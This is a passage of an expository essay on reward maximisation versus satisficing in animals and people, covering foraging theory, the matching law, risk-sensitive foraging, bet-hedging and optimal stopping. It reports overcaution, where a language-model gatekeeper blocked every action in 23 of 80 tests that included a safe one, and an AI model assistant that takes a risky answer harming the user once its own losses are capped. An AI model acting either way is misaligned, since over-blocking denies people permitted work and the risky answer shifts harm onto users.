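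Random mistakes would go in both directions, so Peter Nonacs suspected that the theorem leaves something out. He simulated animals that also had to avoid predators. In his model, an animal has a 5% chance of dying whenever it moves between patches, and a new patch may contain a hidden predator. The longer the animal stays without being attacked, the more likely the patch is to be safe. The best strategy is to stay longer than the theorem predicts, especially for an animal with plenty of energy in reserve. In one of the studies he reviewed, blue jays overstayed more when they had eaten beforehand.

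This is the reply that the critic has misidentified the reward, and it is quite a good one here, because biologists can test it by counting predators and measuring an animal's reserves before it chooses. But it can't be the whole explanation, because animals also overstay where there are no predators. Scholey, Apps and Humphries (2026), in *Stochastic choice drives variability in patch foraging decisions in humans and rats*, reanalysed data from two computer games in which people collected milk or berries, and an experiment in which rats pressed levers for sugar water. The patches yielded less as the 68 people and 8 rats used them. On average, they stayed longer in rich patches and in poor environments, as the theorem predicts, but they stayed too long in all three tasks.

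Garcia and Wikenheiser (2025), in *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*, found evidence against the idea that animals overstay in a patch to learn how good it is. To maximise reward, their four rats should have stayed for 89 seconds when travel took 5 seconds and for 147 seconds when it took 30. The first visits were about right or too short, but visits grew longer as the rats came to know the patches better, and in some conditions they lasted nearly twice the best time. Rats don't always overstay, though. In *Reward maximization assessed using a sequential patch depletion task*, a large sample of rats overstayed when travel delays were short but left too early when they were long.

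An animal with imprecise timing may do best to overstay a little. In the berry example, leaving a minute late lowers the average yield by less than 4%, but leaving a minute early lowers it by 10%. If the bird is equally likely to leave a minute before or a minute after the time it aims for, it does best to aim for about 2.5 minutes instead of 2. Scholey and colleagues found that the same person or rat left the same kind of patch at quite different times, with a standard deviation of about 20% to 50% of the average stay. They say animals might overstay to compensate for this variability, but their data don't establish it. Such compensation also wouldn't easily explain a stay of twice the best length.

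### Equal returns are not the best returns

The marginal value theorem depends on what the next minute will bring. Animals that divide their time between two activities often seem to go by the average return from each activity instead. In 1961 the psychologist Richard Herrnstein reported that pigeons divided their pecks between two keys in proportion to the food they got from each. If $B$ is the rate of responding at an option and $R$ the rate of reward obtained there, his matching law is

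$$\frac{B_x}{B_x+B_y}=\frac{R_x}{R_x+R_y}$$

An animal that follows the matching law gets the same average reward per response from both options. According to *Environmental dynamics impact whether matching is optimal*, researchers have observed matching in flies, mice, rats, monkeys and people.

This can be a mistake. Suppose activity A yields $6-4x$ per unit of time when an animal spends a share $x$ of its time on it, perhaps because the food there needs time to grow back, while activity B always yields 3. The average returns are equal when $6-4x=3$, so a matching animal spends 75% of its time on A. Overall it gets 3 per unit of time, the same as if it had spent all its time on B.

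The total for any share is

$$x(6-4x)+3(1-x)=3+3x-4x^2$$

which is highest at $x=0.375$, where the animal gets about 3.56. At that point A pays 4.5 on average and B pays 3, so it looks as if more time on A would help. It wouldn't, because extra time on A also lowers the return on all the time the animal already spends there. An animal that keeps shifting towards whichever activity currently pays more will pass the best division and stop only when the averages are equal. Herrnstein and his colleague William Vaughan called this process melioration. *Behavior, Reinforcement and Utility* concludes that equalising average returns generally conflicts with the economist's assumption that people optimise overall utility.

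However, many experiments on matching can't be used to distinguish it from maximising. *Matching Behavior as a Tradeoff Between Reward Maximization and Demands* notes that matching appears most consistently when food becomes available at each option after a varying interval and then stays there until the animal collects it. Suppose that every second there is a 30% chance that food arrives at a good lever and a 10% chance that it arrives at a poor one. If the animal has just checked the good lever and has ignored the poor one for four seconds, the chance of finding food is now 34% at the poor lever and 30% at the good one. The animal should therefore visit both. When the rates stay constant, matching is the best of the strategies that choose each option with a fixed probability, according to *Deviation from the matching law reflects an optimal strategy*.

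Experiments can distinguish matching from maximising only when the two lead to different choices. *Reconciling Signal-Detection Models of Criterion Learning with the Generalized Matching Law* cites experiments by Vaughan as cases where matching was suboptimal, and *When Does Reward Maximization Lead to Matching Law?* notes that animals often match even where it doesn't maximise reward. These results count against the claim that animals behave as if they maximise food. They don't show that matching is bad for a wild pigeon, since food that stays available until it is eaten is probably more common in nature than conditions where matching gets the bird less food.

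### Impatience and reward per minute

Animals also look impatient in experiments, often choosing a small reward now over a larger one later. Whether this is a mistake depends on what happens after the reward. Suppose a rat can have 2 pellets after 2 seconds or 5 pellets after 8 seconds. If the next choice comes immediately, the small reward brings 1 pellet per second and the large one about 0.6, so the rat should take the small reward. If a 10-second pause follows either reward, the small one brings 0.17 pellets per second and the large one 0.28, so the rat should wait. A rat that switched in this way would be maximising food per second in both cases, but an experimenter who looked only at the delay before each reward would think its preferences had changed.

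*Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) generalises this reasoning. An agent should wait as long as the reward grows faster, in percentage terms, than the agent discounts it. For example, suppose a fruit gains the same weight every day, with a constant risk of about 5% a day that another agent will take it. On day 10, another day adds about 10% to the fruit's weight, so waiting is worth the risk. By day 20, another day adds only 5%, and the agent should pick the fruit. On this account, an animal in more danger has good reason to be less patient.

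The reply explains some apparent errors but not all of them. As Tannira and Bettencourt acknowledge, pigeons, rats and monkeys tend to take the small reward even when waiting would get them more food overall, and the risk of dying first would justify discount rates only a tenth to a hundredth as high as those observed. In *Monkeys Are More Patient in a Foraging Task*, four monkeys showed more patience in deciding when to leave a patch than in a standard choice between a small and a large reward. They may have given too little weight to the pause after the reward in the standard task, a mistake that monkeys have little chance to make while feeding in trees.

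### When a hungry bird should gamble

A small bird in winter must store enough energy by dusk to survive the night. Suppose it needs 12 more seeds, and one feeder always gives 10 while another gives 5 or 15 with equal probability. Both feeders give 10 seeds on average, but the bird will die if it chooses the safe one and has an even chance of surviving if it chooses the risky one. If it needs only 8 more seeds, the safe feeder guarantees survival, while the risky one still gives it an even chance.

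This is the energy-budget rule, which David Stephens derived in 1981. Let $m$ be the reserves that a bird can expect to have at dusk, $x_s$ the reserves it needs, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of its gains. If the gains follow a normal distribution, with cumulative probability $\Phi$, its chance of survival is

$$P=\Phi\!\left(\frac{m-x_s}{\sigma}\right)$$

A bird that expects to fall 2 units short has a 2% chance of survival at $\sigma=1$ and a 31% chance at $\sigma=4$. If it expects to have 2 units to spare, the same increase in variance lowers its chance from 98% to 69%.

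The bird is maximising the expected value of something other than food, since both feeders offer the same amount on average. Houston and Rosenström (2023), in *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging*, object to papers that treat sensitivity to risk as irrational. In their account, natural selection favours animals that maximise reproductive value, meaning their expected contribution to future generations, which rises with food in steps or along a curve rather than in proportion. Biologists can define reproductive value without watching an animal choose, so it is a much better candidate than utility for a reward that makes the theory testable.

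It can also lead to predictions that a simple liking or dislike of risk would not. Suppose that survival is worth 5 to an animal, and that with somewhat more food it can also breed today, for a total of 7. A safe option gives it just enough food to survive, so it is worth 5. A moderate gamble never threatens its survival and lets it breed half the time, so it is worth 6. A bigger gamble kills it half the time and lets it breed the other half, so it is worth 3.5. The animal should choose the moderate gamble, and rufous hummingbirds have preferred intermediate variance.

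The first experiments supported the energy-budget rule. According to *Irrational risk aversion in an ant*, Thomas Caraco and colleagues found in 1980 that yellow-eyed juncos, small North American birds, avoided a variable feeder when they had plenty of energy and preferred it when they were running short. Later results were much weaker. Houston and Rosenström cite a 2013 count in which only 10 of 35 studies found the predicted switch. Monkeys and people also tend to abandon a risky option after a bad result. The rule never predicts this, because a loss leaves a hungry animal even further from the reserves it needs.

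Garcia and Wikenheiser's experiment with rats shows how hard the rule is to test. When travel was short and food plentiful, the rats spent less time in the patch with variable rewards than in the other patch. When travel was long, they treated the two alike. They became more tolerant of risk when food was scarcer, which seems to be what the rule predicts, although Garcia and Wikenheiser describe the result as contrary to it. The rats never preferred the variable patch, and they were in no danger of starving because the researchers fed them extra chow to keep their weight steady.

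Some of the 25 failures may have occurred because the animals' instincts fit their natural environment and not the experimenter's apparatus. This defence of maximisation would be more convincing if researchers had specified what the animals expected before seeing the results. Houston and Rosenström also describe an experiment in which gorillas and orangutans were neutral towards a gamble when a single cup might or might not hide the food, but preferred the gamble when the food was under one of several cups, even though the odds were the same. It is hard to see how any reward based on food or survival could explain this difference.

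### An agent with nothing left to lose

A limit on survival can change an agent's choices even if its reward is a simple sum with no step in it. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, analysed agents that gain or lose from a budget and must stop when it reaches zero. An agent with budget $b$ can't lose more than it has, so a reward of $R$ counts for it as

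$$\tilde R=\max(-b,R)$$

In their example, an AI assistant has one more answer to give, and the budget is the user's accumulated satisfaction. A satisfied user adds 10, a dissatisfied one costs 20 and a very dissatisfied one costs 100. A moderate answer satisfies the user 90% of the time and otherwise leaves them dissatisfied, for an expected reward of

$$0.9(10)-0.1(20)=7$$

An extremely detailed answer satisfies them 95% of the time and leaves them very dissatisfied the rest of the time. Its expected reward is 4.5, so the moderate answer is better.

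But if the budget is only 10, the user will leave after any bad answer, and the agent loses 10 whether the user is dissatisfied or very dissatisfied. The moderate answer is now worth 8 and the extreme answer 9, so the agent gives the extreme one. With these numbers, it prefers the extreme answer whenever the budget is below 50. If many rounds remain, the budget also gives the agent a reason to be cautious, because it earns nothing more once it has to stop.

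The agent maximises the clipped reward exactly, though anyone who knew the original rewards but not the budget would think it had stopped maximising. The user still suffers the full loss of 100, much as a bankrupt company's creditors bear losses that its owners don't. This result assumes that losses beyond the budget don't count for the agent. If its designer subtracted the whole 100 from its reward, even when the conversation was about to end, the agent would go back to the moderate answer.

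### Lineages that split their bets

*An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* (Brennan and Lo, 2012) shows that, even in a very simple model, natural selection need not produce animals that maximise their expected number of offspring. Each animal lives for one generation and chooses once between nesting in a valley and nesting on a plateau. Three generations in four are sunny, on average. In a sunny generation, a valley nest produces three offspring and a plateau nest produces none. In a rainy generation, the numbers are reversed.

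An animal in the valley has 2.25 offspring on average and one on the plateau has 0.75, so each animal does best by choosing the valley. But if every animal in a lineage chooses the valley, the first rain wipes out the lineage.

Now let every member choose the valley with probability $f$ and pass this tendency on to its offspring. In a large lineage, a fraction $f$ then nests in the valley. A sunny generation multiplies the lineage by $3f$ and a rainy one by $3(1-f)$. Because these numbers multiply over time, the long-run growth rate is the average of their logarithms, as in the repeated coin bet:

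$$\alpha(f)=0.75\ln(3f)+0.25\ln\big(3(1-f)\big)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{0.75}{f}=\frac{0.25}{1-f}$$

so the best value is $f=0.75$. The lineage grows fastest when its members divide their choices in the same proportion as the weather, and it then grows by about 71% per generation in the long run. Biologists call this kind of strategy bet-hedging. It is the Kelly rule with offspring in place of money.

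Thomas Brennan and Andrew Lo simulated five lineages that started with 10 animals each. After 13 generations, the lineage that always chose the valley had nearly 16 million members, about 500 times as many as the lineage with $f=0.75$. Then it rained, and the valley lineage died out. After 25 generations, the lineage with $f=0.75$ had about 174 million members, and the next largest, with $f=0.9$, had about 7 million.

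The result depends on the risk being shared. If each nest had its own weather, about three-quarters of them would be sunny in every generation, and a large lineage that always chose the valley would grow by a factor of about 2.25 every time. Selection would then favour animals that maximise their expected offspring. It also matters that a wrong choice is fatal. If a nest in the wrong place produced one offspring instead of none, the growth rate would be

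$$0.75\ln(1+2f)+0.25\ln(3-2f)$$

which is highest at $f=1$. Every member should then choose the valley, even though the whole lineage shares the same weather.

In the original case, an animal that follows the winning rule expects only 1.875 offspring, fewer than the 2.25 it would expect from always choosing the valley. Brennan and Lo describe this as a primitive kind of altruism. But each animal can still be seen as a maximiser if its reward is its share of the next generation. When three-quarters of the population nests in the valley, the average animal has 2.25 offspring in a sunny generation and 0.75 in a rainy one. An animal in the valley has 4/3 of the average when it is sunny, and one on the plateau has 4 times the average when it rains. Multiplied by their probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4, both come to 1. Neither choice gives an animal a larger expected share, so it loses nothing by choosing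 at random. The animals fail to maximise expected offspring, but their behaviour is consistent with maximising a different reward, which the model specifies in advance.

Brennan and Lo also use the model to explain probability matching, in which people guessing the results of a biased coin choose each side about as often as it comes up. If heads comes up 75% of the time, somebody who guesses heads on 75% of tosses is right 62.5% of the time, but would be right 75% of the time by always guessing heads. (This differs from Herrnstein's law, because a guess of heads is right more often than a guess of tails however the person divides their guesses, so the average returns can't be equal.) The explanation is possible but rather speculative. In the model each animal chooses once and a wrong choice leaves it without offspring, while a person in a laboratory guesses many times and a wrong guess does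 little harm. To apply the model there, we would have to suppose that people carry over a habit from situations like the animals' into the laboratory.

### Good rules and occasional bad choices

Selection acts on inherited tendencies, which an animal applies in many situations, so a tendency can spread if it works well on average even though it sometimes leads to a bad choice. This is a version of the reply that agents maximise over rules instead of individual acts. It also answers an obvious objection to the marginal value theorem, that a bird can't know the average yield of its habitat. Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, cites a proof by John McNamara and Alasdair Houston that a simple rule can learn this average and perform optimally in the long run. Scholey and colleagues fitted a learning rule of a similar kind to their data. The animal keeps an estimate $\rho$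 of the average and moves it part of the way towards each new reward $r$:

$$\rho_{\text{new}}=\rho+\alpha(r-\rho)$$

While the animal travels, $r$ is zero and the estimate falls.

Rules like this can come close to the maximum. In a 1978 experiment that Robson describes, great tits chose between two sources of food without knowing how often each yielded food. They gave up some food at first to find out which was better, and finished within 5% of the highest possible return. Reaching that return exactly can require a very complicated strategy.

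Natural selection may favour a simple rule over a more accurate one if the accurate rule uses more energy. Higginson, Fawcett and Houston simulated the evolution of a rule for how much energy an animal should store at different levels of food supply. In their simulation, animals with more sensitive rules burned more energy. The rule that evolved was much simpler than the optimal one. An animal with that rule sometimes stores the wrong amount, but it could still leave more offspring than a competitor with a perfect rule.

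Robson also gives a reason why selection might produce something like a reward inside the animal. If an animal may have to choose between any two of 100 foods, it would need 4,950 instincts to cover every pair, but only 100 numbers to represent how much it likes each food. It can also use these numbers when it meets a combination that its ancestors never faced. Counting its own offspring would be a poor way to learn which foods to choose, because most animals have too few offspring to learn from, whereas a taste for certain foods reflects the experience of a great many ancestors.

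This is probably the best evolutionary argument for maximisation, but it supports maximising a proxy for reproductive success. A liking for sweetness leads an animal to calories in most natural settings, but in a laboratory it can lead the animal to saccharin, which has none. Such an animal may be very good at maximising its reward while reproducing poorly, even though the reward evolved because it helped the animal's ancestors reproduce.

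### Survival as a minimum

In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2026) argue that evolution gives organisms goals that no single reward can express. They borrow the idea of a minimal criterion from programs that imitate evolution. Such a program keeps every candidate that passes a test, such as surviving long enough to reproduce, instead of scoring each candidate and keeping the best. Candidates that pass can then become very different from one another.

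Mani Hamidi and Terrence Deacon conclude that the most basic goal of living things, to survive and replicate, breaks the completeness axiom. Grass and grasshoppers both persist, in different niches, and there is no fact about which is better. That seems right, but completeness is about whether one agent can rank its own options. A grasshopper may still be able to rank any two leaves it could eat, even if grasshoppers can't be ranked against grass.

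Their argument about everyday needs is stronger. Body temperature, acidity and water all have lethal limits, so Hamidi and Deacon think an animal's drives set minimum conditions to satisfy instead of quantities to maximise. An animal might, for example, try to gather as much food as it can while keeping its risk of death within a limit. Such an animal can violate independence, like the saver who accepts at most a 5% chance of ruin, and it may need to choose at random. If a day of foraging carries a 2% risk of death and a day of hiding carries none, an animal that accepts an average risk of 1% a day should forage on half of its days. Maximising a single expected reward never requires an agent to randomise, because one option is always at least as good as any random mix of options.

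Experiments are needed to show whether animals have such limits. The existence of lethal temperatures isn't enough evidence, because an animal that maximises its reproductive value would also have good reason to stay well away from temperatures that kill it. It need not have a fixed cap on its risk of death, and might accept a little more danger for a lot more food. Foraging on only half of its days would also be weak evidence for a cap, since the animal could be foraging when it is hungry and hiding when it is full. A better test would offer an animal increasing amounts of food for a slightly greater risk. If it refused to go above some level of danger for any amount of food, that would be evidence for a cap.

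A minimal criterion also fits some kinds of selection better than others. In Brennan and Lo's simulation, four of the five lineages were still alive after 20 generations, so all four had met the criterion of survival. But one of them had 20 times as many members as the next largest, and it would soon have crowded out the others if they had been competing for a limited number of nests. Over the long run, merely surviving is enough only for organisms that don't compete closely with faster-growing ones, as when one insect eats leaves and another eats wood.

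## Satisficing: stopping at good enough

An animal that only has to survive could try to get enough food instead of as much as possible, and people sometimes set themselves minimums too. A woman selling her house might decide to take the first offer of at least $200,000, even though a later offer might be higher. The economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing, a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice". The $200,000 is her aspiration level, the lowest value she counts as good enough.

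### Simon's house seller

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon objected that the standard model requires people to list every possible outcome of each option, rank the outcomes consistently, and usually attach a probability to each. He saw no evidence that people do this, or could do it, in choices of any complexity.

Simon's main simplification was to sort outcomes into two classes, satisfactory and unsatisfactory, with values of 1 and 0. Someone selling a house in the 1950s might have considered any price of at least $15,000 satisfactory. The decision maker picks out some satisfactory outcomes, then looks for an action that can lead only to those. If the options come up one at a time, the decision maker takes the first that meets this test and stops searching.

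A chess player who finds a forced checkmate doesn't keep looking for a better one. Simon tried satisficing on two middle-game positions. Eight moves by each side allow about $10^{24}$ sequences, but he looked only for a clearly winning position and dropped any move that had a good reply. He could then settle each position after examining fewer than 100 lines of play.

One objection is that $16,000 and $25,000 are both satisfactory, yet any seller would prefer $25,000. Simon answered that offers often arrive one at a time, so the seller doesn't have both to choose from. He added that dividing prices into satisfactory and unsatisfactory might be a fair approximation if extra money mattered much less to her above a certain price.

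A critic could also say, and formally be correct, that Simon's seller is a reward maximiser, with a reward of 1 for a satisfactory price and 0 for anything else. But if she received both offers on the same morning, she would surely take the $25,000. The 0-or-1 reward describes how she ends a search, but it leaves out part of what she wants, because it gives both offers the same value.

Simon suggested that the aspiration level rises when people find satisfactory options easily and falls when they don't, so that most searches eventually end. Some people look for more options before they lower their standards. When Simon gave students and friends a problem in which one choice led to either a very large profit or ruin, with no way to calculate the odds, they disliked being limited to the choices on offer and tried to invent safer ones.

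### A forager that needs only enough

Simon's second model, in *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956), describes a simple organism looking for food on a network of paths. It can see a few moves ahead, and it wanders at random until it sees food, then goes straight to it.

Suppose that one junction in 10,000 has food, ten paths lead on from each junction, and the organism can see three moves ahead. Each move then brings 1,000 new junctions into view. If it has 100 moves in which to spot something, the chance that it sees no food is

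$$0.9999^{100{,}000}\approx 0.00005$$

or about one in 22,000. If it could see only two moves ahead, it would view 10,000 junctions in the same time, and would fail more than a third of the time. *4.3 Simon’s satisficing forager model on a lattice*, a loose computer version of the model, also demonstrates how much vision and fairly direct movement matter when food is rare.

The organism can look after several needs in the same way. If it also has to drink, it can store some food and some water and go for whichever will run out first. It never needs to know how much water a unit of food is worth. This works because its sight and its stores are good enough for its surroundings, so it may not work for every creature. But the model shows that an agent can meet several needs reliably without calculating a maximum, or even having a single scale on which to calculate one.

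### When the best rule is a threshold

Stopping at good enough can also be the best possible policy. Suppose that offers for a house are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, where 1 is the highest price anybody would pay, and that each offer costs the seller 0.01 in time and trouble. She accepts the first offer of at least $a$. The average accepted offer is halfway between $a$ and 1, and she needs $1/(1-a)$ offers on average to get one. Her expected result is therefore

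$$\frac{1+a}{2}-\frac{0.01}{1-a}$$

which is highest at $a=1-\sqrt{0.02}\approx 0.86$.

| Threshold | Average accepted offer | Average number of offers | Expected result after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 2.5 | 0.775 |
| 0.86 | 0.93 | 7.1 | 0.86 |
| 0.95 | 0.975 | 20 | 0.775 |

In this example, a seller who is too easily pleased does exactly as badly as one who is too fussy. To see why 0.86 is the best threshold, suppose she has an offer of 0.70. The next offer has a 30% chance of being higher, by 0.15 on average, so another look is worth 0.045, well above its cost. At 0.90, another look is worth only 0.005, which is less than it costs, so she should stop.

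This calculation is an example of optimal stopping. A seller who follows it acts like a satisficer with an aspiration level of 0.86, because she takes the first offer that meets that level. In *Satisficing*, a survey of more than 60 years of research, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) note that optimal search rules often take this form. Simon worked out such a rule in the appendix to his 1955 paper.

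In Simon's version, the seller must sell by a certain day, and the lowest price she should accept on any earlier day is what she can expect to get if she waits. Suppose she has three days, with one offer a day between 0 and 1 and no other costs. On the last day she has to take whatever she is offered, which is 0.5 on average. On the second day she should accept 0.5 or more, which raises her expected price to 0.625, so on the first day she should hold out for 0.625. Her standards fall even though she is maximising, so a falling aspiration level isn't by itself evidence of satisficing.

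An optimal rule can take this form even when the searcher knows nothing about prices in advance. In the secretary problem, an employer sees applicants in random order, can only rank them against each other, and must accept or reject each one on the spot. She has the best chance of hiring the top applicant if she rejects the first 37% and then takes the first who beats everyone so far. Participants in experiments usually stop sooner. Artinger and colleagues cite Peter Todd and Geoffrey Miller's suggestion that people may want a good applicant on average, rather than the best chance of getting the top one, and that a shorter search serves that goal better. A defender of maximisation can again reply that the critic has misidentified the reward.

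### Sellers who don't know the odds

Simon thought that most sellers could not calculate his optimal rule, because doing so requires "virtually complete information as to the probability distribution of offers" for every future day. His claim that people satisfice is mainly about people who lack this information.

Suppose the seller believes offers go up to 1, but the market has weakened and nobody will pay more than 0.8. If she sticks to a threshold of 0.86, she will never sell. If she had known, she would have set the threshold at 0.67 and earned 0.67 on average.

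Simon expected a real seller to start high, see what offers she gets and adjust. Suppose she asks for 0.95 at first and lowers her threshold by 0.05 after every offer she rejects. She can then expect about 0.81 after costs in the stronger market, where the best possible is 0.86, and about 0.60 in the weaker one, where the best possible is 0.67. She gives up a little in both cases, but doesn't need to know which market she is in.

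A maximiser could do better by assigning probabilities to the possible markets and updating them after each offer. But the seller would need good probabilities for markets she has never seen, and time to do the calculation. If her initial probabilities were bad enough, she might do worse than with the cruder rule.

Used-car dealers set prices much as Simon expected. Florian Artinger and Gerd Gigerenzer studied 628 of them and found that 97% used a form of satisficing. Most started in the middle of the price range for similar cars and cut the price by about 3% if the car hadn't sold after 24 days. Dealers with more competitors nearby cut prices sooner, which makes sense because a car that buyers ignore in a busy market is probably overpriced.

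Artinger and colleagues report that a standard economic model of competing sellers also fits the average price and the spread of prices in this market, but doesn't correctly predict how individual dealers change their prices over time. For instance, two nearly identical cars on the same lot can have different prices just because one has been there longer. A profit-maximising dealer should use what he learned from the first car to price the second. So an as-if model may fit a market's overall prices even when the dealers in it don't set prices the way the model assumes.

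In his 1978 Nobel lecture, Simon complained that leading economists, including Milton Friedman, treated research on how firms actually make decisions as outside economics. He found it ironic that economists insisted businessmen maximise, yet accepted theories of business that were only good enough.

### Several goals with no common scale

Simon's rule extends easily to several goals. A house can be good enough if its price, size and location each pass a separate test, so the buyer never has to decide how many square metres a shorter commute is worth. Sometimes no house passes all the tests. In 1962 Heinz Sauermann and Reinhard Selten worked out how a buyer might then adjust the tests, and Selten later developed this into aspiration adaptation theory.

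The decision maker first divides each goal into steps. As Selten explained in a lecture, the possible combinations of levels form a grid, and people don't know at the start which points on it they can reach. They find out by trying. Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models*, set out Selten's rules for moving around the grid:

- If no option meets all the aspiration levels, lower one of them by a step. Selten called the goal that gives way the retreat variable.
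- If some option does meet them all, raise the level of the most urgent goal that can go up without ruling out every option.
- When no level can go up any further, stop and take an option that meets them all.

Suppose a saver scores funds from 0 to 4 on return and on safety. A share fund scores 4 for return and 1 for safety, a mixed fund 2 and 3, and a bond fund 1 and 4. She first looks for a fund that scores at least 3 on both, but there isn't one. If she is more willing to compromise on return than on safety, she lowers her minimum for return to 2, and the mixed fund qualifies. No fund would qualify if she then raised either minimum, so she buys the mixed fund.

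Now suppose that she had started with no expectations, and that safety is more urgent to her. She would raise the safety level to 4, then the return level to 1, and end up with the bond fund. She has the same funds and priorities as before, but she chooses differently because she started with different expectations. No fixed ranking of the three funds could produce both choices, so satisficing differs from maximising a single reward. An experimenter could look for this difference by changing what people expect before they choose.

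If she knows about all the funds, she still meets Sen's standard of choosing something that no alternative beats. When the process stops, no available fund is at least as good on both goals and a full step better on one, because otherwise she could have raised a level. A defender of single rewards could add her earlier hopes to the description of her situation, as with the car that had to remember which side of the street it had used. But that would mean treating her starting point as part of what she wants.

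A 2009 study by Avi Rosenfeld and Sarit Kraus, described by Hegelich and colleagues, also tested Selten's theory on people who were trying to optimise. It examined 98 programs written by computer science students. In one task, the program had to search shops for a low price, and the best policy was to accept anything below about 789. In the other, it had to find the most profitable price and quality for a product, which required solving two equations. The students' grades depended on how well their programs did, and the students could use as much computing power as they liked. None of the programs used the exact solution. Independent judges found that about three-quarters followed something like Selten's theory. These programs dealt with the most urgent variable first, stopped when it was good enough, and lowered the target if it proved too ambitious.

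The study is good evidence against the claim that intelligent people compute a maximum whenever they can. It is weaker evidence about results, because some of the shopping programs accepted any price below 800, and such a program will nearly always choose the same shop as one with a limit of 789.

### Targets that nobody can reach

Under Selten's rules, a decision maker can keep lowering their aspirations until an option passes, however bad it is. Hegelich and colleagues therefore add a floor for each goal, below which the aspiration level cannot go. If every option falls below at least one floor, the decision maker rejects them all. These floors resemble the saver's fixed limit on the risk of ruin.

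They built the rule into a small language model that approves or blocks actions proposed by other software. The model blocked every action in 80 tests where all the proposed actions were harmful, but it also blocked every action in 23 of the 80 tests that included a safe one. A version without Selten's rules, which had "none of these" as an extra choice, also blocked everything in all 80 harmful cases and was overcautious less often. However, this version failed when the operator changed the priorities or the floors, because it had no way to take them into account. Floors can therefore be useful to an operator whose limits change, but a model doesn't need them to reject a set of bad options.

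A second 2026 paper examines what happens if an agent never lowers its target. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, analyse a rule for repeated choices between options whose average rewards the agent has to learn. They call it risk-sensitive satisficing. The agent always picks the option with the highest value of

$$I_i=\rho_i(\bar r_i-S)$$

where $\rho_i$ is the share of past choices that went to option $i$, $\bar r_i$ is the average reward it has given so far, and $S$ is the aspiration level.

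Suppose somebody has eaten at restaurant A 80 times and enjoyed 50% of the meals, and at restaurant B 20 times and enjoyed 40%. If her aspiration level is 30%, A has a value of $0.8\times0.2=0.16$ and B has a value of $0.2\times0.1=0.02$, so she goes back to A. If it is 60%, the values are $0.8\times(-0.1)=-0.08$ and $0.2\times(-0.2)=-0.04$, so she tries B again. She therefore chooses the more familiar restaurant when both meet her aspiration level and the less familiar one when neither does. The hungry birds that switch to a variable feeder behave similarly.

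If her target lies between the true averages of the best and second-best options, only the best one can satisfy her, and the rule maximises very well. In 2019 Akihiro Tamatsukuri and Tatsuji Takahashi proved that, with such a target, the rule's total loss compared with always choosing the best option stays below a fixed limit however long it runs. But to set the target there, she would have to know roughly how good the two best options are, which is what she is trying to find out.

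If the target is out of reach, she never settles on one restaurant. Suppose she insists on enjoying every meal. A falls short of this by 0.5 and B by 0.6, and the two values balance when she goes to A about 55% of the time and to B about 45%. She will keep eating at the worse restaurant nearly every other day, however much evidence she collects. Shinriki and colleagues found the same pattern in 1,000 simulated runs with eight options and a target of 100%. The total loss grew in proportion to the number of choices made.

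They reduced it by letting the evidence lower the target. Their program calculates how likely the worse option's record would be if that option were as good as the best one. After 20 meals at B, the record is still about two-thirds as likely on that assumption, so the diner shouldn't rule out that B is as good, and the program lowers her target from 100% only to about 70%. After 200 meals with the same success rate, the record is about 2% as likely. The target then falls to just over 50%, and she goes to B only about 2% of the time.

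In these simulations, flexible standards help an agent that has set its target too high. No one knows whether any animal uses the rule. Unusually, it predicts that abandoned options come to look about as good as the current target. For example, if hunger raises a rat's target, the rat should value a poor lever it has given up on more highly when it is hungrier.

### How people search

To test whether people satisfice, experimenters have to observe the search as well as the final choice. Andrew Caplin, Mark Dean and Daniel Martin did this in *Search and Satisficing* (2011). Each option was a sum written out in words, such as "seven plus four minus two", and paid its value in dollars. A list contained 10, 20 or 40 options, and each option involved either three or seven additions and subtractions. When people simply chose from a list, they missed the best option 38% of the time. This error rate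 rose from about 7% on short lists of easy sums to about 65% on long lists of hard ones.

In a second version, participants could change their selection whenever they liked, and the computer paid them for whatever they had selected at a random moment within two minutes. They therefore had a reason to keep the best option they had found so far selected. Most of their changes were to options of higher value, so they were evidently working through the list one option at a time. They tended to stop once they had found an option above a certain value. This threshold was lower when the sums were harder, as optimal stopping predicts, because each option then takes more effort to evaluate. But it was higher for longer lists. If people can go back to earlier options and each option takes the same effort to evaluate, the best threshold doesn't depend on how many options remain, so this result is evidence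 against people calculating precisely when to stop. Perhaps they expected to find better options in a longer list.

Real goods are harder to study, because the experimenter has to know how much each person likes them. In *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure* (2011), Elena Reutskaja, Rosemarie Nagel and colleagues had students rate a range of snacks. The students then had three seconds to choose one from a screen that showed 4, 9 or 16 of them, while a camera tracked their eyes. They were good at choosing the snack they liked best among those they had looked at. Their searches fell between those of a strict satisficer, who would have stopped at the first acceptable snack, and those of someone for whom looking took no effort, who would have continued until time ran out. They became more likely to stop as time passed, and if they had already seen something they liked. They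 also tended to look first at certain parts of the screen, and more often chose the snacks shown there.

Another eye-tracking study, which Artinger and colleagues describe, gave people a choice of familiar instant noodles. Peter Boatwright and two colleagues found that separate aspiration levels for each feature predicted the choices much better than a single utility for each packet. When people found a packet that met all their standards, they looked at it a little longer to check, then stopped searching. People seem unwilling to put price and flavour on one scale even for a choice as minor as noodles.

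According to Artinger and colleagues, people who can learn from experience come close to an optimal stopping rule, and participants in search experiments generally choose the best option they have seen. So the evidence for satisficing is mainly about when people stop looking. It doesn't suggest that they are indifferent between a good option and a better one once they have found both.

Searching for longer can bring a better result without making the searcher any happier. In *Doing Better but Feeling Worse* (2006), Sheena Iyengar, Rachael Wells and Barry Schwartz followed graduating students from 11 American colleges and universities as they looked for jobs. At the start, 548 students filled in a questionnaire about whether they usually look for the best option or settle for one that is good enough. The maximisers, meaning those who scored above the median, earned average starting salaries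 of $44,515, compared with $37,085 for the rest. Yet they were less satisfied with the jobs they took, and felt more anxious and pessimistic during the search.

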